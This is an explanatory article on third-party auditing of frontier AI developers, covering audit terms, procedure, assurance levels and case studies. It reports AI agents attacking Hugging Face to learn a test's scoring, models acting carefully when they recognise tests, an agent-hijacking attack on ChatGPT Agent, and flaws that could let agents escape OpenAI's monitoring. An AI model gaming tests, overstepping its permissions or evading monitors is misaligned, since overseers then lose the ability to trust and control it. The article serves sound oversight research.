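# Third-party auditing and industry assurance of frontier AI systems

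## What is checked, by whom, and for whom

In third-party auditing of frontier AI, an organisation outside an AI company checks the company's claims about the safety and security of its systems. Frontier systems are those near the limit of current capability, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The companies that build them, called frontier developers, include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). These companies test their own models, sometimes with outside help, and publish reports on many of the results. In January 2026, Kahn wrote in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that consumers, businesses and governments still had to take the companies' word for what those tests showed.

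### The information gap

A developer knows which tests it ran and which it dropped, how its models behave in internal use, and who can access its most sensitive files. Outsiders know what the developer chooses to publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives some idea of how large this gap is. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed one section of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. Its staff drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

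There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a model might help someone make a chemical weapon could itself help that person, and a full description of a safeguard makes the safeguard easier to break. Developers also hold customer data and trade secrets. But an outsider may need this material to judge a risk. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a person familiar with talks between developers and assessors describes disputes over such information and redactions of it.

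Publishing more therefore helps only up to a point. A reader usually cannot tell from a published test result exactly how the developer ran the test, whether the result would hold in ordinary use, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Brundage and colleagues base much of their case for auditing on this problem. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded a non-profit that campaigns for audits, and some of his co-authors work for assessors or for an insurer that would use audit results, so they are not neutral. But this part of their argument does not depend on trusting them, because it follows from the fact that developers hold the evidence.

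Publication still matters because an auditor needs something specific to check, and it would be useless to confirm only that a company "thought about safety" before a release.

The gap also distorts competition. A careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one without paying for the precautions. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, the careful developer gets little in return for what it spends.

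### One claim, five terms

Suppose a developer claims that its security team would detect anyone who used stolen access to reach the weights of its best model. (Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. A thief with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards.)

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do, and it can provide evidence about part of this claim. If the developer uses an AI model to watch its access logs, testers could mix records of staged thefts with records of ordinary work and count how many thefts the model flags. This would give them a detection rate under test conditions, but it wouldn't show whether the monitor runs on every server that holds a copy of the weights, or whether anyone responds to its alarms at night. The detection rate may also be misleading. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party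 AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend remain hard to build.

An *audit* is an outside party's check of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. The auditor would first establish what counts as detection under the claim, how quickly it should happen, and on which machines. Then the auditor would ask for a list of every place where the weights are stored, read the logs, interview security staff, and review how they responded to past alarms. The monitor's detection rate would be one piece of evidence among several. It is hard to make sure that the list is complete, and any copy left off it would go unchecked. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem.

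*Certification* is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. The IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former international association of accreditation bodies, lists ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, as one basis for certification. A developer with that certificate has shown a certifier that it manages security in a recognised way. The certificate does not establish whether the developer's staff would catch a particular theft. It is also not a promise of compensation. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, which reproduces the international vocabulary for such statements, notes that they provide no contractual or legal guarantee in themselves.

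*Accreditation* is a formal finding that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent enough to do the work. In Britain, the national accreditation body, UKAS, is developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. In the example, a customer would learn something about the certifier from its accreditation, but nothing directly about the weights.

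*Assurance* means both justified confidence in a claim and the activities that produce that confidence, such as testing, audit and certification. Two customers may believe the same thing about a model's weights on very different grounds if one has read only the developer's blog post and the other has an auditor's report. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to grade how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can give.

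Usage is looser outside specialist circles. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology uses the same phrase for a range of practices, including audits. So a company that announces an "independent assessment" may mean a few days of model testing or several months of work inside its offices.

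### The parties

The developer makes the claim and decides how much an outsider may see, unless a law or contract specifies the access. An assessor is any outside body that evaluates the developer, even if its work falls short of a full audit. Relying parties act on the assessor's conclusion, usually without seeing the evidence. They include banks that build services on the model, insurers, investors and government ministries. A standard-setter writes the assessment criteria. A public authority can make rules for all of these parties and punish violations.

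Relying parties are the reason to hire an assessor, and Brundage expected in January 2026 that they would drive demand. He told Kahn that business customers might insist on audits before they buy, and insurers before they write a policy. Investors might too, particularly if OpenAI or Anthropic went public. These forecasts were also hopes, but insurers do have a clear motive, since some have excluded AI-related harm from their policies because they cannot yet price the risks.

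Assessors come in several kinds:

- Non-profits, such as METR. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though developers supply it with access and with free use of their models.
- Commercial evaluators, such as Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Its chief executive, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, has joined the public debate over who should audit the auditors.
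- Large consultancies, such as Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is arranging with Anthropic to carry out model evaluations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).
- Government institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

The organisations that assess frontier AI systems all draw on a small pool of people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably a few hundred people work on frontier AI safety at specialised non-profits and government institutes. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found that private assurance firms were struggling to recruit and to keep pace with the technology.

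One organisation can also fill several roles. The AI Underwriting Company insures AI risks, writes standards for the businesses it insures, and has given money to Brundage's institute. The US government buys AI systems, tests them through CAISI and makes the law. An assessor described as independent may therefore be independent of some of the other parties but not all of them.

### Model, system, organisation

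The narrowest assessments examine only a model. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, let METR read the model's raw reasoning text, and answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up before publication. Such testing can reveal a good deal about what a model can do, but it cannot establish whether an intruder could steal the weights.

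A deployed system is the model together with the software, filters and account controls around it. In July 2025 CAISI attacked one such system, ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that the testers found two security flaws, which they initially dismissed as unexploitable. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and this attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. A team that tested only the model would have missed the software flaws, and a conventional security team might have found them but dismissed them as unexploitable.

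Even a thorough product test leaves out most of what the company does. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before release, or never release it. The model's weights may be poorly protected. Managers may press a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one component and drawing conclusions about the whole. They want auditors to examine the organisation: its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would need different evidence for this, such as board minutes, approval emails and staff interviews. They would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, information security failures, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

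When Brundage and colleagues surveyed auditing practice in December 2025, most assessors still looked at models, and the team knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. The work has widened since. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of sections of Anthropic's risk reports and a three-week attempt to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents.

### From voluntary commitments to embedded evaluators

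Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. By August 2024 sixteen had done so, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. That month OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary pre-release framework for frontier models. Illinois passed S.B. 315, which ML Strategies describes as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of such models. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic in pledging to admit embedded evaluators, outside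 assessors who work inside a developer with close to an employee's access. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in late September, and in October Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* dates OpenAI's agreements with four assessors to 16 November and judges them weaker than Altman's pledge. In December the White House announced that the accord's signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

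### Who should do the checking

Supporters of voluntary assurance want the industry to arrange outside checks by agreement, without a dedicated regulator. Supporters of licensed auditing want a public authority to license and supervise the private auditors who do the checks. Supporters of public inspection want the state to send its own inspectors. The three groups disagree about whether backing private assurance with a public regulator would strengthen it or lead private bodies to do less. They also disagree about whether an auditor can be independent of a developer that chooses and pays it.

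## How an audit of a frontier developer is carried out

An assessor invited by the developer, a licensed auditor and a state inspector would all do much the same practical work, but nobody has settled how to do it. The most detailed proposal comes from Brundage and colleagues, who drew on financial auditing, aviation safety and other fields with a longer history of outside checks. They wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they fully define it, did not yet exist in December 2025, so their procedure is mostly a design. Only its least demanding version had gone through early trials.

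Suppose a developer sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on a customer's computer. Customers use it ten million times a day, and the developer claims that it does not delete their files without permission.

### Scope and claims

The auditor and the developer first agree a contract that sets out the scope and aims of the audit and the auditor's responsibilities. They then define the claim being audited precisely enough that evidence could contradict it. If the claim is that an agent does not delete files without permission, for example, they have to decide whether overwriting a file with an empty one counts as deleting it, whether an instruction to tidy up a folder counts as permission, and whether "the agent" means only the version on sale or also the one that the developer's own engineers run with wider permissions. A developer that can settle these points after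 seeing the results will nearly always find an interpretation under which it passed. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors register their questions, measures and pass marks before testing, as scientists often do with experiments. The auditor should still be free to widen the scope later, because some problems only become apparent during the work.

Even an accurate audit can lead readers into an abstraction error about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues describe four common ways for this to happen:

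- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier version, such as an internal research model or one with looser safeguards for a particular customer.
- The configuration in the test differs from the one that customers use. A new tool or a relaxed filter can change how a system behaves while the model inside it stays the same.
- Parts that are safe separately are unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out in small steps as an agent.
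- The company protects its public product well but leaves its research systems or stored weights exposed.

They also want the lead auditor to look at the company's computing hardware, because a large amount of unexplained computing may mean an unreported training run.

The parties also have to decide which harms the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues compared their four risk categories with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The categories covered every incident except those that involved specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

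An audit can be useless even if its scope looks sensible. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The paper also warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the paper notes that most industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. This criticism partly applies to the four categories, since discrimination is not one of them.

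### Criteria

The auditor needs a standard to judge the evidence against, and the developer's own safety policy is the easiest one to use. *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes how such policies usually work. Internal teams first assess what a model can do, then whether the safeguards are adequate, and outsiders can support either stage. An auditor can check whether the teams did both assessments and whether the results support what the company announced. This standard is weak when the policy promises little, because the developer can then comply easily.

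Law could set a higher standard, but so far it contains few substantive requirements. Brundage and colleagues found that developers generally must have a safety policy, and that the level of detail required depends on the jurisdiction. They also found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers information security, misuse and unintended behaviour, and partly covers harms such as emotional dependence.

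The field has few accepted practices so far, and no agreed set of criteria detailed enough to audit against. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California's governor had asked a group of experts to advise on whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

The developer's policy for the coding agent, for example, might promise only that staff will test for "destructive actions" before a release. An auditor could confirm that they did so and still have no basis for saying how many deletions are too many. A rate of one in ten thousand might be tolerable for hobby projects but disastrous for hospital records. If neither law nor accepted practice sets a limit, the developer will probably choose it.

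### Three kinds of access

An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on their access to the model. With access through the ordinary interface, often called black-box access, the auditor sends requests and reads the replies as a customer would, though preferably with a higher limit on the number of requests. This is enough to disprove some claims. For example, a single unauthorised deletion refutes the claim that the agent never makes one. Black-box access cannot establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a filter or a trained refusal may be hiding it. To test for the ability, the auditor needs a version of the model without those safeguards.

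A reasoning trace is the text that a model produces while it works through a task, before it gives its answer. If an agent deletes an important folder, its trace might show whether it mistook the folder for rubbish or knew that it mattered. However, a trace may be an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer. Auditors can use internal documents to establish whether the developer followed its own release procedure or published only its flattering results. Neither source can rule out a training run that the developer kept out of the documents it handed over.

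An auditor with white-box access can also examine the model's weights and training records. With the weights, the auditor can train the model a little more to see whether a hidden ability emerges, or study its internal activity for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Training records can show whether the developer trained the model on the auditor's test questions. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outside evaluators need controlled access to model internals and to the origins of the training data to find hidden vulnerabilities. Even complete access to a model will not show whether managers would delay a profitable launch after a bad result.

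### Confidentiality

Each person given access to a developer's secrets adds to the risk of a leak, so Brundage and colleagues propose borrowing methods from industries that already share confidential information safely. Auditors can work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, sign confidentiality agreements with penalties, and divide the most sensitive material so that no one person sees all of it. Companies negotiating a merger do something similar with "clean teams", whose members may read the other side's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

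The developer should not be able to see the auditor's tests, since it could then prepare its next model for them. One technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that hides data even from the machine's owner. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

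When a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditing standards already provide. An independent mediator would settle disputes quickly so that the developer could not win by delaying. This would work only if the developer had something to lose from a bad report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* in 2026 that the companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

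### Tests, records and interviews

The auditor might begin by repeating a sample of the developer's own tests to check the results. It would then run tests of its own design. For the coding agent, these could involve practice computers containing both valuable and disposable files, and a long list of ordinary jobs. Other testers would do adversarial testing, often called red-teaming. Auditors need to choose their own methods for this, because a developer can choose a test that it will pass.

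To protect the results, the auditor checks that the tested version matches the one customers receive. The developer also promises not to keep the test material or train on it, and the auditor can hide distinctive marker text in the material to check later whether the developer kept that promise.

Meanwhile, other members of the team read records and talk to staff. They compare the release checklist with the dates on the test results, read reports of past incidents and ask the engineer who approved the launch what would have stopped it. Brundage and colleagues value this work partly because it helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. A safety document deserves more scepticism if the team that wrote it had a week to justify a fixed launch date than if the team could have blocked the launch.

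### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose the auditor runs the coding agent on 300 independent tasks and sees no unauthorised deletion. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. A higher failure rate would make 300 clean runs even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. For *n* clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

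At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 1% means 100,000 unauthorised deletions a day. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but 300 runs are too few to show that. An agent that failed once in a thousand uses would pass all 300 about three times in four, yet it would cause 10,000 deletions a day. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, the auditor needs about three million clean runs, and even that result would be compatible with ten deletions a day. Three million runs may be feasible for a short task if software can check the outcome, but they are much less practical when each run takes hours or an expert has to read the output.

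The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real use. If 1% of real uses involved a type of shared drive that the auditor's practice computers lack, and the agent wrongly deleted files on those drives one time in ten, customers would suffer 10,000 deletions a day. Three million clean runs on the practice computers would reveal none of them, because extra runs tighten the bound only for the kinds of situation the auditor sampled.

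The average is even less informative when misuse is deliberate, because an attacker searches for a request that works and then reuses it. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of a random sample of harmful requests may therefore offer little protection against someone who has found one it misses. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want testers to attack safeguards vigorously instead of only sampling ordinary requests.

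The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine runs in ten and is always careful in those, only 30 of the 300 runs are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound for ordinary use rises from about 1% to about 10%. If it recognises every run, the auditor learns nothing about ordinary use, however many runs there are. The auditor usually doesn't know how many runs the model recognised. Reasoning traces can help, because a model may write that it suspects a test, but the lack of such a remark is only weak evidence that it didn't.

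### What evaluators say about their own methods

People who do this work raised the same problems in 2026. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it was very hard to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that models were becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

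Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that test results become less reliable as the subject grows from a model to a whole system and then to several agents acting together. This is awkward for *Frontier AI Auditing*, which she co-wrote. A wide scope keeps an auditor from mistaking one safe component for a safe company, but it also adds sources of variation that nobody can yet measure well.

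Lack of time makes these problems worse. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four working days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model.

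Evaluators have an interest in asking for more time and access, but also in making their tests look useful, so their doubts about those tests carry some weight. No one NPR interviewed dismissed the tests altogether. Conrad Stosz, chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, ranked evaluation results among the best available evidence on model safety. Mallen thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

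Audit methods need testing as well. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that an assessment method should cover both how people built a system and how it performs, and that the method's designers should provide evidence that it is usable and effective. Brundage and colleagues recommend, as one measure of audit quality, checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If they don't, a reader can't tell how much of a favourable report is due to the developer and how much to the choice of auditor.

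### Corrections and the report

Before the auditor finishes, the developer can correct factual mistakes. In the invented case, it might show that one of the "customer files" was a temporary file the agent had created a minute earlier, and the auditor should accept that correction. But a request to call the overall result "reassuring" would be an attempt to influence the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want developers to comment only at fixed points, and want the audit record to show the developers' objections and the auditor's responses. If the two sides still disagree, an arbitrator can decide without delaying the rest of the audit.

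The final report should state what the auditor examined, what was left out and the reason for each omission, including any refusal of access. It should also give the auditor's conclusion, reservations and recommendations for fixing any problems. The reasoning should be full enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps. The complete report would go to the company's board and senior managers, and in some cases to a regulator. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

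An auditor's recommendations are not binding by themselves. Broadband Breakfast reports that Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the Center for Democracy and Technology's paper, has said outside testers need other tools besides their tests to change how companies behave. If the auditor of the coding agent recommended a confirmation step before every deletion, the developer could leave the product unchanged unless a customer, insurer or public authority required the step.

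### The four assurance levels

The report should also state the audit's AI Assurance Level. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates for the four levels as loose and very uncertain. Their dates for the top two levels depended on large investments starting soon.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | When feasible, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
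| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months, at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

**AAL-1** is an audit of one system. The auditor can query several versions of it through an interface, read reasoning traces, switch safety filters on and off, and see a limited set of internal documents. The auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The audit can catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policy and its paperwork. It will miss abilities that take skill to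 draw out and anything the company deliberately hides. People in some other professions would not call this an audit.

**AAL-2** rests mainly on evidence that the auditor gathers directly. The auditor can remove all safeguards, sample the training and testing logs, and interview staff from several departments. The company also hands over its unredacted safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. The auditor could report having reproduced the company's internal tests and confirmed that managers followed the release procedure. Such an audit can expose carelessness and selective use of favourable results. But the auditor still trusts that the samples are representative and that the company is not deceiving anyone, and so could miss a secret training run.

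An **AAL-3** audit covers the whole company. The auditors have the weights of every model, the training data and continuous access to internal communications about safety and security. They may interview anyone relevant, and they review major decisions as managers make them. They can conclude, for example, that the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. They have to trust that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. A conspiracy between several parties or tampering with chips before delivery could still defeat the audit.

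**AAL-4** is for people who assume that the developer will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. Several teams that share no tools or staff would inspect sites at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Their conclusion would have to hold even if a well-funded developer had tried to evade the checks. The teams would rely on very few assumptions, mainly that nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat and that long-studied encryption methods are sound.

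Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest this second group could be defined as companies that have, within the past year, built a system no more than three months behind the best. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible, and called for trials of both.

The developers whose systems could do the most damage would receive an audit in which the auditor assumes they are not lying. That may be enough for a business customer who worries mainly about careless work, but it would not satisfy a rival government or anyone who suspects that a developer is secretly running a dangerous model.

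The higher levels are hard to reach largely because of the completeness problem. Auditors can partly address this problem by accounting for the developer's computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a month and reliable records cover 97, any hidden training run that month used at most three units. But this method would not reveal that an employee took a copy of the weights on a memory stick or that an engineer switched off a safety filter, because neither act needs much computing power.

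### When a conclusion lapses

AI systems change so often that an accurate finding can become misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. For the coding agent, the auditor might write that the finding holds for one named version, with the confirmation step on, and only for files on the customer's own computer. If the developer then let the agent manage cloud storage, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor reviewed the change.

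Different parts of a company need checking at different intervals. Management and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new model or a serious incident should prompt a separate review. Filters and settings can change at any time, so only automatic monitoring can keep up with them.

Deciding which changes matter is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for when an error is large enough to affect their opinion, but AI auditors have not agreed on an equivalent. If every small update suspended the finding, customers would soon ignore the suspensions, but a series of updates that each looked trivial could add up to a different product.

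The auditor also has to find out about changes when they happen. One way is to station staff inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants and the largest financial institutions. Brundage and colleagues also suggest data diodes, devices that let information out of a data centre but no commands in. An auditor could use one to confirm that certain machines were still running the audited model, without being able to interfere with them. A third idea is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that could let a developer prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else. Such proofs currently need too much computing power to be practical at this scale.

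An auditor without any of these tools would have to monitor the system from outside. Researchers have made some progress in detecting changes to a model's weights from its answers alone, but they don't yet know how reliable the method is. They have done little work on whether outsiders could detect changes to a system's standing instructions or filters, which a developer can alter without changing the model.

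## What private assessors have examined so far

Private assessors have so far done much less than Brundage and colleagues propose. They have usually examined one part of a developer's work, such as a written safety argument, a test method or an incident, on terms the developer had accepted beforehand. Nearly all the cases below took place at OpenAI or Anthropic, which invited the assessors.

Much outside assessment still consists of short tests before a release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates of these tests from developers' and assessors' own reports. METR had about a week with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and SecureBio had eight days with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A week may be enough to measure some of a model's abilities, but it is too short to check the developer's reasons for thinking the model is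 safe. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both let METR look at part of that reasoning.

### Reviews of a developer's reasoning

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible "sabotage risk", the danger that a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties it might later take on under its own safety policy. Two Anthropic researchers and METR reviewed it.

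METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the report's conclusion and Anthropic's claim that it would also hold for future models within a stated range. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the public version left out anything important. But METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it warned that its procedure would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. It still considered the review a significant step towards the scrutiny it hoped to see.

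OpenAI's request was narrower. The company was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone could download and train further. To find out what a malicious user might achieve, OpenAI had trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could make it. This took a lot of resources, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method. According to METR (2025), OpenAI considered a recommendation in scope only if it concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or add new ones, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on such risks.

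Anthropic repeated its arrangement in 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the company's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, with access to passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research and development. Both times METR issued two reviews, one of the original text and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, and said it expected the company to revise the public report accordingly. The reviews appear to have improved the written arguments, but they do not show that Anthropic handled a model any differently.

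METR also gained more freedom to publish. Some of its earlier contracts had required it to submit evaluation reports to the developer for approval. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks of several companies' internal use of AI, and the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide text. METR nevertheless said it had not designed this pilot to provide robust accountability.

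### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents communicated with one another, although the company had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. While it was still investigating, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

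On 29 July, OpenAI and the assessors agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. METR had published close equivalents of the first six in a proposal the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which is a fair question, though the answer could shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

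The assessors were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. For this visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which record what individual agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI's staff had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the assessors could not tell how much other activity the search had missed. They raised this, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler search, including some they already had. The assessors checked for gaps by drawing 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the transcripts covered the vast majority of the relevant activity, though they could not rule out that agents had altered some of the records.

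The extra visits also let the assessors correct a misreading. They had taken a recurring term in the messages for the name of a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI said it had shut that model down and that its own researchers could not use it either.

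Most transcripts were extremely long, so the assessors left much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. They did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

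OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, but not the broad scope and terms of the work. The assessors could say whether important information was missing, and they reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. One of these cut direct quotations of the agents' reasoning from more than 100 in the private report to the 30 that OpenAI allowed in the public one.

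The assessors also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they wrote that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, but a reader cannot tell how much blunter the report would have been without this concern.

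The assessors' scope excluded much that would matter to a worried customer: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. They also had no mandate to check OpenAI's own report on the incident, which they had not seen before both reports came out on 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

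METR wants investigations of this kind to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it has asked that outside experts lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and that these experts be able to run the models involved and study the training data.

### Testing OpenAI's monitoring system

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood also each had a researcher at OpenAI for a separate assessment. They wanted to find out how much of the activity of OpenAI's internal AI agents the company monitored, and whether an agent could switch the monitoring off or get around it. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied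 them, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

METR found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system that could have let agents escape monitoring or exceed their permissions. It also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, as reported in CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. At the lower figure, a quarter of that traffic would have gone unmonitored even if the monitor worked perfectly. The estimate describes the system on 21 July, when OpenAI was expanding it.

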